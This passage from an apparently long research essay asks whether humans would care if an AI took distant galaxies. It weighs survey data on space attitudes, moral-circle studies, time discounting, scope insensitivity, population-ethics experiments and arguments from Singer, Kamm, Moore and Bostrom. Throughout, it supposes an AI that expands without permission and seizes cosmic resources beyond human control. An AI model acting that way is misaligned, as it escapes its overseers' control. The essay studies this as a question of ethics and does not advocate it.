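But the treaty is weak evidence that people care about distant galaxies. No country could have used one in 1967, so governments gave up nothing by promising not to claim any. They also had more urgent reasons to sign, such as keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit and preventing a contest for territory on the Moon. Governments have been less willing to accept limits on resources they might use. Fewer than twenty countries have ratified the Moon Agreement of 1979, which calls the Moon and its resources "the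 common heritage of mankind". Hornsey and colleagues note that President Donald Trump signed an order in 2020 to encourage American companies to invest in space mining, and that Luxembourg put 200 million euros into the technology.

The public seems to support the existing rules. In Fehler's survey, most people wanted their country to obey international space law. About 17% of Indians favoured disregarding the treaties, compared with around 5% of people in the other countries. But people can respect a treaty because they want peace between countries, without caring about the places it covers.

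### Exploring space and living there

Most Americans support space exploration, but few want to live in space. In YouGov's *Space and Aliens* (2026), a survey of 1,105 US adults, 67% favoured sending astronauts to the Moon and 52% favoured sending them to Mars. Only 26% thought a colony on the Moon was a good idea, while 35% thought it was a bad idea and 39% weren't sure. Only 15% said they would live in space permanently if they could afford it, and 66% said they would not. An AI that took Mars would therefore interfere with few people's plans for their own lives, although some who would stay home may want others to go.

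Support for expanding the human presence beyond Earth is broader but not very strong. Global Strategy Group asked voters to rate six benefits of the space economy. Expansion came last, with 24% calling it very important, 34% somewhat important and 42% not important. No more than 14% called any of the other benefits, such as jobs and national security, unimportant. This supports denying WEIGHT, since people care much more about what space does for life on Earth. It gives less support to denying CONCERN, because 58% gave expansion at least some importance. Voters could also choose up to three of ten words to describe how space exploration made them feel, and 53% chose curiosity while only 11% chose indifference.

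Other surveys find that people put Earth first. Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 10,329 US adults. Scientific American reports that 65% of them thought it essential for NASA to stay involved in space exploration, but only 12% thought sending astronauts to the Moon should be a top priority. In Fehler's nine countries, monitoring the climate and searching for dangerous asteroids were far more popular than going to the Moon or Mars. The United States Studies Centre's *Looking up from Down Under in 2025* (2025), a survey of 1,500 adults, found that Australians ranked space tenth out of eleven industries to develop.

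But Australians also valued space for more than its practical uses. About 58% wanted the government to fund space research even if it brought no immediate benefit, and fewer than 10% disagreed. Two thirds thought it important to invest in space practices that protect the environments of both Earth and space, while 7% disagreed. Because the question combined the two environments, people who cared only about Earth's environment could also have agreed.

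People who value space mainly as something to study would lose very little if an AI took distant galaxies, at least in any period they are likely to care about. The AI would need at least 100 million years to reach a galaxy 100 million light years away, and the light showing what it did there would take another 100 million years to reach Earth. Astronomers could therefore go on studying the untouched galaxy for at least another 200 million years.

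In the UK, people seem unsure whether space activity is worth the risk. In *Public Attitudes to the Space Industry Revealed in the PAS 2025 Report*, Thomas reports that 47% of 5,281 people surveyed in early 2025 thought the benefits of the space industry outweighed its risks, compared with 49% for nuclear power and 80% for vaccination. Some of the other 53% may have thought the risks and benefits were about equal, or had no opinion, so Thomas's conclusion that most British people think the risks are greater doesn't follow. People who engaged a lot with science were about twice as likely to see a net benefit as those who engaged little (61% against 31%). This may be because learning about the industry makes people like it more, or because people who already like it learn more about it.

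National rivalry also affects how much people care about space. About three quarters of American voters agreed that the US can't allow countries like China or Russia to surpass it in space, even if staying ahead means spending more. Yet only 18% thought the government was spending too little on space programmes. People like this might resent an AI that took the galaxies, even if they had no use for them, because it would have overtaken humanity.

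The survey question closest to the fate of the distant universe is "Do you want life spreading into the cosmos?", from *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017). The survey accompanied Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, and its first 14,866 respondents had all chosen to take part. They were probably much more interested in the long-term future than most people are, so even a large majority among them would not show what the public wants. The question also doesn't specify what kind of life would spread, so someone could answer yes and be happy for conscious machines to fill the galaxies. Someone could answer no because she wants the galaxies left alone, or because she doesn't care about them and so has no wish for life to spread.

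### Who should be in control

People may object to an AI taking galaxies because nobody gave it permission, whatever they think the galaxies are worth. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults. Respondents most often said that international scientific organisations should determine the course of advanced AI, with national government agencies a very close second. Respondents trusted AI companies and their leaders much less. About 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation of AI and gave participants a short explanation of the main terms beforehand, which may have affected the answers.

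An AI that set off for other galaxies without asking would already be outside human control. However, the fears that people rated as the strongest reasons against building advanced AI were human extinction, humans becoming feeble and power ending up in too few hands, which are mostly fears about life on Earth. Someone who wants AI under control so that it can't hurt her family may not object to an AI that is certain to leave Earth alone, but someone who thinks humans should decide what happens to the universe would still object.

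That second objection, about who decides, could disappear if the AI asked first and people agreed to give up galaxies they had no plans for. But many people might first want to know whose agreement counted. Participants in the British workshops wanted every country to have a say in major decisions about space, though they disagreed about whether the countries that had invested the most should have more influence.

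### From asteroids to galaxies

Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 60 trillion times as far away as the Moon. Galaxies would also go to an AI instead of a human company or country, and people would get nothing in return. The distance might make people mind less, but the other two differences might make them mind more. In the mining studies, people approved of a plan after reading about valuable minerals and profits that would exceed the costs. Many workshop participants thought that any activity in space should bring some benefit to people or the environment, though others had no objection to purely commercial projects as long as they did no harm. An AI that used galaxies for a goal no human shares would be wrong by the first standard, but might do nothing wrong by the second if the galaxies were empty.

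Many people also have no settled opinion about space. About a third of Australians gave neutral answers to many of the questions. When the researchers asked what share of the government's science and technology research budget should go to space, two thirds chose a figure between 11% and 60%. Most of them can't have thought space that important, given that they ranked it near the bottom of the list of industries. In the YouGov survey, 7% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of planet Earth. So if a poll found that 7% of people minded losing a distant galaxy, it would be hard to know whether any of them really did.

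Neutral answers don't prove indifference either. Someone may answer "not sure" because she has never thought about the question, can see both sides, or doesn't care. According to Gisborne and colleagues, people in the workshops said they had never thought about how to govern space, but it now seemed important and very complicated. By the end, all of them considered the issues very important. But they had just spent two days in science and space centres with enthusiastic experts, and might have cared less a month later. They had also been discussing bases on the Moon and mines on Mars, which could affect their grandchildren.

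A direct test could use the same method as the American mining study, which divided 559 people into six groups of about 93. A researcher could vary who takes the resources (a company, a government or an AI), what they take (an asteroid, the Moon or a distant galaxy), and whether people benefit. That makes 18 combinations, so groups of the same size would need about 1,700 people. The researcher would have to tell participants that Earth is safe, because otherwise their answers might reflect fear of the AI. Participants would also need to know that the galaxy is empty, because 77% of voters in the Global Strategy Group survey believed that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, and many of them might object on its behalf.

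A survey would also need to measure how much people care, because it is easy to say that an AI shouldn't take a galaxy when you give up nothing by saying so. Researchers would do better to ask how much of something else people would give up to prevent it, such as money for medical research on Earth. They could then ask some people about one galaxy and others about 20 billion to see whether concern grows with the number, though people often give much the same answer whether a question is about one of something or thousands.

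## How human concern changes with distance, time and numbers

Psychologists and economists have studied whether people care less about strangers than about friends, less about lives saved in a century than about lives saved today, and more when more is at stake. All three questions are relevant to an AI that takes distant galaxies, because nobody's friends or relatives live there, the AI would need billions of years to get to most of those galaxies, and it could reach about 20 billion of them.

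CONCERN, the premise that the fate of distant resources makes a difference by human values, depends on whether concern shrinks to very little or to nothing, because even very little concern can amount to a lot when multiplied by twenty billion. It also matters whether people give the same answer when a researcher words the question differently. If they don't, their answers may not reflect a settled value.

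### From family to rocks

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) analyses a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. In one question, people divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a similar sum adjusted for local incomes, between a random stranger from their own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world, both with the same standard of living. Averaged across countries, they gave the stranger from anywhere in the world about $375.

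Suppose a person gives the compatriot's satisfaction a weight α_C and the foreigner's a weight α_F, and that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of money. She then does best to give the foreigner the share

$$\frac{\alpha_F}{\alpha_C+\alpha_F} .$$

A share of 37.5% means the foreigner counts for 60% as much as the compatriot, so people's concern falls only moderately between someone in their own country and someone who may live on the other side of the world. When interviewers asked people to do what was morally right, the average share for the closer recipient changed by less than one percentage point across all the questions.

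But this method compares two weights and does not show how large either is. Someone who cared equally about both strangers would split the money evenly, whether they cared deeply or hardly at all. The money was also imaginary, and people could not keep any of it. There is some evidence that the answers reflect real concern, since people who split evenly were about six percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave the more distant recipient nothing.

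Nobody can give money to an empty galaxy, so the closest test of concern for one is a study by Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*. They asked 131 Americans to divide 100 "moral units" among sixteen groups, drawn as rings around a centre. The nine inner rings covered people, from immediate family to everyone on all continents, and the next three added animals on Earth. The thirteenth ring covered all animals in the universe, including aliens, the fourteenth all living things in the universe, the fifteenth natural things such as rocks, and the sixteenth "all things in existence". An empty galaxy would belong in one of the last two.

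Some people say their concern reaches that far. When Waytz and colleagues asked participants to click on the ring that best showed the extent of their moral circle, liberals chose outer rings more often than conservatives. Conservatives also gave more of their units to humans (correlation of 0.32). This difference was smaller (0.14) among another 263 people who could hand out as many units as they liked. Their totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³, so they clearly didn't all mean the same thing by a "unit".

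A person who gave the outer rings nothing may still have cared about them a little. With only 100 units, she may have wanted to put her family first. The instructions also described the units as a capacity to help and be generous, and nobody can do much to help a galaxy. But someone who gave a unit to rocks and other natural things may have been thinking of the Grand Canyon. If she did mean galaxies, one unit is a lot, because it gives lifeless nature as a whole 1% of her concern.

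Newer scales are better at detecting weak concern. *Moral expansiveness short form* says that early studies asked only whether something was inside or outside a person's moral circle, while later ones distinguish degrees of concern, from basic moral rights to obligations that override all others. Adults rank things in a fairly stable order. According to *The developmental origins of moral concern*, they put family, friends and members of their own group at the centre, animals and the environment near the edge, and villains outside. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People* reports a similar order in four studies of Chinese participants, with foreigners near the edge and murderers outside.

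The distance in these studies is social rather than physical, so a murderer in the next street may get less concern than a forest on another continent. The results give no reason to think that people would care less about an empty galaxy if it were another billion light years away. If they care little about it, that is probably because it is lifeless and has nothing to do with them.

### Lives saved later

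In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed about 3,000 American households and asked people to choose between two government programmes that cost the same. In one version, the choice was between saving 100 lives now and saving 200 lives in 25 years. Other versions used different numbers of lives and delays of 5 to 100 years.

For the median person, saving one life now was worth as much as saving 2.3 lives in five years, 6 lives in 25 years or about 44 lives in a hundred years. But people disagreed widely. About 47% preferred saving 100 lives now to saving 7,000 in a hundred years, while roughly 10% preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer lives. Someone who chose the 100 over the 7,000 may have given future lives no weight, or some weight that was less than a seventieth of the weight they gave present ones.

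Over the time it takes to reach another galaxy, it makes an enormous difference whether people discount future lives at a constant rate or a falling one. Cropper and colleagues put the median discount rate at 3.4% a year over a hundred years. At that rate, the weight of a life 100 million years from now would have more than a million zeros after the decimal point. But the median rate over five years was much higher, at 16.8%, so the rate seems to fall as the delay grows. They also considered a curve on which each doubling of the delay divides a life's weight by the same factor. Between 25 and 100 years, that factor is about 2.7 for the median person. If the pattern continued, a life in 100 million years would count for about one twenty-billionth of a life now. Lives that far away would therefore count for practically nothing at the constant rate, even when added up across galaxies, but each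 would keep a little weight under the slower decline. Nobody in the survey was thinking about such delays, so neither calculation shows what people would say about them.

The reasons people gave for saving lives now suggest that many of them didn't think future lives mattered less. In the Washington, D.C. area, Cropper and colleagues asked people who had always chosen to save lives now why they had done so. About 31% said technological progress would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Both reasons are doubts about whether a programme to save lives later was needed or would work. Another 32% said one should live day by day, which sounds more like a real preference for the present.

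Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, gave 401 people different versions of a survey. He found that their apparent preference for present lives over future ones varied widely between versions, because some questions made them think about things like uncertainty and others didn't. With many of the versions, people showed no such preference. The discount that Cropper and colleagues measured is therefore partly a product of how they asked, and it is weak evidence that people think the distant future matters less in itself.

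The hope that technology will solve the problem doesn't apply to an AI that burns up stars, since no later invention could restore the hydrogen. But uncertainty could still reduce concern. Someone who gives future people the same weight as present ones may see little loss in an AI taking a galaxy it reaches in 100 million years, because she doubts that humans would ever have used it.

### Twenty billion times very little

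Cappelen and colleagues write a person's concern for others as a sum. If u(x) is the satisfaction someone gets from consuming x, and person i gives person j's satisfaction a weight α_ij, her total satisfaction is

$$U_i = u(x_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\,u(x_j) .$$

This formula sets no upper limit on how many others she can care about. Someone who applied it to galaxies would be like the person described earlier, who gives each galaxy a billionth of Earth's weight and so values them all as much as twenty Earths. But most people don't seem to add up their concern this way.

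Human concern hardly grows with the size or number of what is at stake, a pattern psychologists call *scope insensitivity*. The best-known evidence is a 1992 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, which asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. On average, people told that the nets would save 2,000 birds offered $80, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88.

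Researchers disagree about what the study shows. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and offer an amount that reflects how they feel about it. The economist Michael Hanemann blamed the questionnaire, which also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of all the birds. Anyone who went by the percentages had little reason to offer more for the larger numbers. Another economist, Richard Carson, reviewed similar tests in 1997 and found that in most of them people offered more when more was at stake. People's budgets also limit what they can offer. At $80 for 2,000 birds, saving 200,000 would cost $8,000.

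Carson's finding shows that people are not completely insensitive to numbers, but the sum over galaxies needs concern to rise almost in proportion to the number. Suppose a person gives one galaxy a weight w, and her concern for N galaxies is

$$W(N)=w\,N^{s} .$$

If s is 1, her concern is proportional to the number, and if s is 0, she cares no more about 20 billion galaxies than about one. If w is a billionth of Earth's weight, all the galaxies together matter as much as Earth when s is about 0.87, 1% as much when s is about 0.68, and about 0.014% as much when s is 0.5. The average offers in the bird study correspond to an s of about 0.02, which would make 20 billion galaxies count for 1.6 times as much as one.

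Scope insensitivity helps defenders of the indifference view deny WEIGHT, the premise that the difference is large enough to matter compared with nearer concerns, but not CONCERN, because people who offered $80 for the birds cared about them. It also doesn't settle which of a person's answers to believe. Someone who would pay $80 to save one galaxy and $80 to save all 20 billion might value them all together at only $80, or might value each at $80 and have failed to multiply.

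She might also consider the share of galaxies lost rather than the number. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. Someone who thinks this way may care little about the loss of one galaxy in 20 billion but be appalled at the loss of every galaxy within reach, even if she never adds up the losses. In that experiment, though, the preference for the larger share weakened when people thought more carefully.

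### Whether more happy people make things better

The strongest case for caring about unused galaxies comes from the total view, according to which adding happy lives makes an outcome better. Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in total, to test whether ordinary people agree.

In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of one million people who were neither happy nor unhappy, and rated how much better or worse it would be with one more person. The scale ran from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08. People therefore thought that adding a happy person improved the world about as much as adding an unhappy person worsened it. This is hard to reconcile with the person-affecting view, which holds that adding someone who would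 otherwise never have existed can't make an outcome better.

A second experiment, with 369 people, found the same pattern and also that the size of the existing population mattered. Adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.64, compared with 4.74 for a world of 10 billion. This could mean that people who start from a crowded Earth care less about adding billions more people elsewhere, though someone who thinks of each galaxy as a separate, empty world might care more.

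Caviola and colleagues then asked 789 people to compare civilisations that would last for millions of years and differ only in size. Participants who read about happy civilisations preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, with an average of 5.12 on a scale where 7 was a strong preference for the larger civilisation. With 10 million people against 1 million, the average fell to 4.33. With 10 billion against 1 billion, it was 3.71, so people slightly preferred the smaller civilisation. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people.

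Some participants may have been thinking of overcrowding. Several mentioned it in their comments, even though the instructions had ruled it out and given each civilisation several Earth-like planets. Participants also weren't told that these would be the only people in existence, so someone who wanted each civilisation to have 1.5 million people might have been glad to have thousands of such civilisations. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that most people want the universe to hold as many happy people as it can.

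When people had to choose between a happier population and a larger one, even huge increases in the larger population's size had little effect. In a further experiment with 461 people, one group chose between 1,000 people at the highest possible level of happiness (+100) and a larger population at half that level (+50). On a scale from 1 (definitely the smaller population) to 7 (definitely the larger), people who answered quickly averaged 2.71 when the larger population had 100,000 people and 2.91 when it had a billion, 10,000 times as many. People asked to think long and hard averaged 3.28 and 3.55. They gave more weight to total happiness than the quick responders did, but on average still leaned towards the smaller population.

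People were more sensitive to numbers when the lives were bad. In the experiment that compared civilisations, their preference for the smaller of two unhappy civilisations grew as the populations rose, and was strongest when the choice was between 1 billion and 10 billion people. Many people might therefore care much more about an AI that filled the galaxies with suffering minds than about one that only used up the stars.

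How much suffering people would accept depends heavily on what they are asked. In one experiment, where happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture, people thought on average that about 75% of a population had to be happy for their world to be better than no world. When Caviola and colleagues described happiness and unhappiness as mild and equally intense, the average fell to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. But Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a related study in which people wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. The paper suggests that people might be equally cautious about settling space, but says researchers should test this directly. Someone who insisted on a 100-to-1 ratio might prefer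 a galaxy that an AI had filled with unfeeling machines to one settled by humans, 5% of whom were miserable.

The finding that people welcome extra happy lives also needs more testing. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, just above the midpoint of 4. Participants in the later experiments first saw a happiness scale, and the new person was at the very top of it, which may have encouraged them to say yes. David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which commissioned two reviews of the later paper, calls it a strong start but wants follow-up studies before anyone is reasonably confident about what people in general think.

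### Losing the whole future

Views about human extinction are another test of whether people care about a future they will never see, because extinction would prevent everything that humanity might have gone on to do. Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 British people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. People who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third.

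Going from no catastrophe to 80% of people dying adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to 100%. But only extinction ends humanity's future, so someone who cares a lot about that future should think the second step is greater. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, using different descriptions. The table shows the percentage in each group who thought the second step was greater.

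| What participants read | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but unless everyone dies, humanity goes on to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

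Without prompting, most people thought mainly about the victims. They gave the future more weight when reminded that it existed, and most found extinction uniquely bad when told that the future would be wonderful. Their concern for the future was weak at first, but a few sentences were enough to bring it out. The reminder may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, but the utopia description also gave people new information, and it makes sense to mind losing a wonderful future more than an ordinary one. The pattern was similar in both countries, although the sterility version made no clear difference among Americans.

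Schubert and colleagues' results for zebras may be the most relevant to an AI that takes galaxies. They included an animal species because they expected people to focus less on the immediate harm if the victims weren't human, and they chose zebras because losing them would probably affect humans very little. With less attention on the victims, more people noticed the loss of the species. An AI that takes an empty galaxy has no victims, which might make people think about what the universe as a whole has lost, or might leave them with nothing to care about.

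Unlike extinction, an AI that takes only distant resources would leave people a future. Nothing in the utopia description requires other galaxies. Humanity could live on Earth for a very long time without war, crime or sadness, and the AI would only prevent it from having that kind of future on a much larger scale. Judging by the comparisons of civilisations, most people care far less about the size of a good future than about whether there is one.

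*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that about two thirds of Americans in two surveys, and 70% of Chinese participants, thought extinction would be bad. Between 21% and 27% in each survey said it would be neither good nor bad. Some of the strongest reasons people gave for thinking it bad went beyond the pain of dying, such as the destruction of all human progress and humanity's duty to protect future generations.

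The priority people gave to reducing the risk of extinction depended on the question. In one American survey, 63% agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, people ranked it against seven other issues, and it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The surveys had different respondents, but many people who call something the highest priority may not have compared it with anything else. A survey that asked only about distant galaxies could overstate how much people care about them in the same way.

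Coleman and colleagues also tried to make people think about scale. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for reducing the risk to become society's top priority. The median answer was 20% in the control group and 9.5% in a second group, which had first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million. Yet when both groups weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other current issues, the second group did not give it significantly higher priority. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value had no effect on people's priorities.

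Teaching people how many galaxies are within reach might work the same way. They might agree that a figure of 20 billion makes the loss larger, but still put healthcare first.

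## Whether distance matters morally and whether unused resources are a loss

Surveys can show that most people care little about distant galaxies, but not whether they are right. People have often failed to see what mattered morally. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) gives slavery and the subjugation of women as examples of wrongs that often weren't obvious at the time, even to the victims. The strongest version of the indifference view is that people who don't care about galaxies aren't making a mistake of this kind. One argument in moral philosophy suggests that they are, because distance alone is never a reason to care less. Another is that every unused star is a loss, because it could have supported people with good lives.

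### Discounting by the metre

Economists usually discount a benefit by a few per cent for each year people have to wait for it. *Against the Social Discount Rate*, a 1992 essay by the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen, compares this with discounting by distance. Distant events often matter less to a decision because people know less about them or can do less to change them. But Parfit and Cowen thought it absurd to say that a harm becomes less bad by some percentage for every yard between the victim and the person who caused it. They saw no better case for discounting by the year.

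If someone discounted harm by 1% for every thousand kilometres, a person on the opposite side of the Earth would count for 82% as much as a neighbour, which may sound tolerable. An astronaut on the Moon would count for about 2%. For a settler on Mars, even at its closest to Earth, the figure would have about 240 zeros after the decimal point, so a billion deaths there would matter less than one bruise on Earth.

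The discount could level off, so that nothing counted for less than, say, 1% of what it would count for nearby. This avoids the absurd result about Mars but doesn't help the indifference view much, because twenty billion galaxies at 1% each would still count for as much as 200 million nearby galaxies.

The best-known attack on the moral importance of distance is Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer argued that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant ought to do it. Someone who walks past a drowning child should wade in, even though her clothes will get muddy, and it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is ten yards or ten thousand miles away. In *Outsiders* (2004), Singer wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had disputed this claim about distance in itself. He accepted that distance can make help less certain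 to reach the right person and do any good.

That uncertainty is enormous for a galaxy a billion light years away. It may well excuse people from trying to protect the galaxy, but it doesn't make the loss any smaller. However, Singer's principle only requires people to prevent bad things, and it doesn't settle whether an AI using up an empty galaxy is bad. Someone who accepts the principle can't dismiss the loss because the galaxy is far away, but could still argue that it doesn't matter because nobody lives there.

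### Kamm's reply

The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks that nearness can strengthen a duty to help. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, quotes the two cases she relies on. In the first, a visitor to a foreign country walks past a pond in which many children are drowning. Only she can help, and she can save one of them by putting the $500 in her pocket into a machine that triggers a rescue device. The second case is the same except that the pond is in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks the visitor has a stronger duty to pay in the first case, even if the children's need is equally vivid to her in both.

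Kamm's explanation starts from the idea that morality allows people to give their own interests and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. She suggests that people who use this permission may take on a duty in return to look after what is connected with them, such as the area near their means of helping.

Kamm offers this only as a possibility, and an experiment by the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann has weakened the intuition behind it. They found that people may feel slightly more obliged to help in the near case, but apparently because the visitor sees the suffering more directly. When they kept directness the same, distance made no difference. According to the lecture notes, this also undermines an argument often drawn from Singer, that people's moral judgements are unreliable because distance sways them. Singer's principle doesn't depend on that argument,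 so the experiment weakens Kamm's position more than his.

Even if Kamm is right about ponds, her reply doesn't apply to things that no human will ever meet. It concerns duties to help strangers, and an empty galaxy has no one to help. In *The new problem of distance in morality* (2004), she notes that philosophers don't consider the duty not to harm people weaker at a distance. The makers of an AI that destroyed an inhabited galaxy therefore could not use her argument as an excuse.

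A weaker duty to help also doesn't imply a smaller loss. A mother may save her own child before two strangers without believing that two deaths are less bad than one. Whether an AI's expansion conflicts with her values depends on how bad she thinks the result is, but Kamm's argument is about what she has to do. Kamm's reasoning could even extend some people's responsibilities into space, because she points out that people can be near to or far from things other than the person who needs help. A company with probes circling a star in another galaxy would have its means of helping there, however far away its offices were.

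Some philosophers defend discounting the future in a similar way. Moral philosophers broadly agree that the rate at which economists discount wellbeing just because it comes later should be zero. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen suggests that they may have neglected reasons that depend on a person's relation to those affected, like a parent's reason to favour her own child. One of Parfit's objections was that such reasons don't justify discounting grave harms. A parent may spend more on her own child's birthday than on another child's, but she may not poison the other child to benefit her own. Such partiality can therefore justify spending money on Earth instead of on protecting galaxies, but it doesn't show that the galaxies are worth nothing.

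### Two worlds that nobody sees

Most of the galaxies within reach are so far away that nobody on Earth could ever see what an AI did there. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore tested whether something can matter if nobody ever sees it. He asked readers to imagine one world as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and another that was just a heap of filth. Nobody could ever live in either world or see it. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one.

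Moore was arguing against Henry Sidgwick, who had written in *The Methods of Ethics* that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no human could ever contemplate. If Moore is right, an AI that took apart a spiral galaxy could make the universe worse without anyone noticing. On Sidgwick's view, a lifeless galaxy matters only for the experiences it could give people or the lives it could support.

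The test has three weaknesses. People have to imagine the two worlds to compare them, so it is hard for them to tell whether they want the beautiful world to exist or just prefer the picture of it. Someone who would pick the beautiful world when the choice affects nothing else may also not give up a cup of coffee for it, in which case she accepts CONCERN but not WEIGHT. And an AI wouldn't necessarily leave a heap of filth behind. A star inside a shell of solar collectors might be dark and orderly, and some people might find it beautiful.

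Moore came to give the unseen world less importance. Later in the same book, he agreed with Sidgwick that beauty nobody sees has negligible value compared with the enjoyment of beauty. In *Ethics* (1912), he held that nothing is good in itself unless it involves some consciousness.

But someone who sides with Sidgwick can still think the galaxies matter. Tarsney and Thomas (2022) point out in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that he was arguably a total utilitarian. A total utilitarian can dismiss the beauty of Andromeda and still care a great deal about the people who could live there.

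### Counting the lives that stars could support

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that humanity loses something every second that the stars go unused. His argument has four main premises.

1. Stars are pouring out energy that nobody uses and nobody can recover.
2. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people.
3. Those people would have lives worth living.
4. An outcome is better the more such lives it contains, whenever they take place and however many other people there are.

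To estimate the loss, Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes that it has about 10¹³ stars. Computers built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If a simulated brain is conscious, the number of human minds the supercluster could run at once is

$$\frac{10^{13}\times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38} .$$

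If each mind lives for a century, delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ for each second of delay. Bostrom also gives a more cautious figure for readers who doubt that computers could run human minds. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" when writing about delay, after which people could still use the remaining stars. Writers now usually use it to mean the loss from expansion into space that fails or goes wrong, according to *Astronomical waste*, a reference article for the effective altruism community. An AI that permanently takes the galaxies causes that kind of loss. By Bostrom's cautious assumption, the 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach could support 2 × 10³¹ people at a time, compared with the total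 of about 10¹¹ humans ever born.

Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should put avoiding catastrophe ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades uses up very little of the time available, while a catastrophe could lose all of it. If the stars stay usable for at least a billion years, raising the chance of ever settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least ten million years, which is 1% of a billion.

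The second premise is only about what people could do. If they would never have settled the galaxies, the AI doesn't stop those lives from existing. But even a 1% chance of settling them all would leave an expected loss of 2 × 10²⁹ people at a time. Bostrom considers the third premise fairly safe, since a civilisation that could settle a supercluster could probably make life there at least bearable. However, technical progress doesn't guarantee good lives. Forethought argue that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of humanity's gains in wellbeing.

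The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Bostrom notes that non-utilitarians who value friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty can also accept it, as long as they think each additional life adds about as much value as the one before. But in the experiments described earlier, people welcomed extra happy lives only weakly, and less as the population grew.

The premise also implies that, for any population of people with wonderful lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers reject it. For example, suppose people could fill either the Milky Way with wonderful lives or 20 billion galaxies with lives a millionth as good. The second option contains 20,000 times as much wellbeing, so it is better on the total view. Critics of Bostrom's argument have three main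 ways to reject the fourth premise.

### People who never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If an AI reaches other galaxies first, the 2 × 10³¹ people who could have lived there will never exist, so its arrival isn't worse for anyone. Many people find this convincing, since they want people to be happy but see no reason to create more people just because they would be happy.

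The main objection is the *non-identity problem*, which Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a community choosing whether to conserve or deplete its natural resources. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for a couple of centuries and then much worse for a long time. But the choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries, nobody alive would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. As long as their lives are worth living, depletion isn't worse for any of them, yet it seems a bad choice.

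Bostrom makes the same point in a footnote. Almost any action with large effects on the future leads to different sperm fertilising different eggs, so on a person-affecting view the action typically changes no future person's wellbeing.

This is a problem for the indifference view, whose defenders usually care about Earth's future. Suppose an AI spares everyone alive today but leaves the planet with a slowly failing climate, so that by the year 2500 life is poor and short. Its arrival has also changed who is born. On a strict person-affecting view, the people of 2500 have lost nothing, for the same reason that people who might have lived in Andromeda haven't. Someone who uses this view to dismiss distant galaxies must also dismiss most of her own descendants.

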